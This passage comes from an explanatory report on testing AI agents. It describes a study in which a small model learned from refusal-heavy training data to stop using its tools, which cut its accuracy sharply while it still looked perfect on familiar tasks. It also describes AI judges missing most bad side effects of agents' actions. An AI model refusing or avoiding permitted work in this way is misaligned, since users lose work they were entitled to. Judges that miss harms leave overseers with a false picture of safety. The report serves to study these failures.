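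Kovalenko and Redchych also encountered the opposite problem. A small model learned to stop using its tools because widely used public training data contained many examples of refusals. Its accuracy on one part of a standard test fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, although it looked perfect on tasks like those in its training. After they filtered out the refusals, accuracy recovered to 84.8%. The model had become harmless in the same way as plan A, and the developers would have missed the problem if they had tested only on familiar tasks.

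Both of these projects check an agent's actions against rules that people wrote in advance. *Task Success Is Not Enough* records whether a change was authorised but not how serious it was, so an unwanted comment counts as much as a disastrous email. Testers who want to find unexpected harm need a judge that can recognise it, and current AI judges do this poorly. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), a test of AI judges on long computer tasks, the best of ten, GPT-5.5, correctly labelled only 24.1% of 232 bad side effects, compared with 77.7% of critical mistakes. It may have detected a problem in other cases but put it in the wrong category. But a hospital that relied on such a judge to count side effects could easily conclude that its safeguards were working better than they were.
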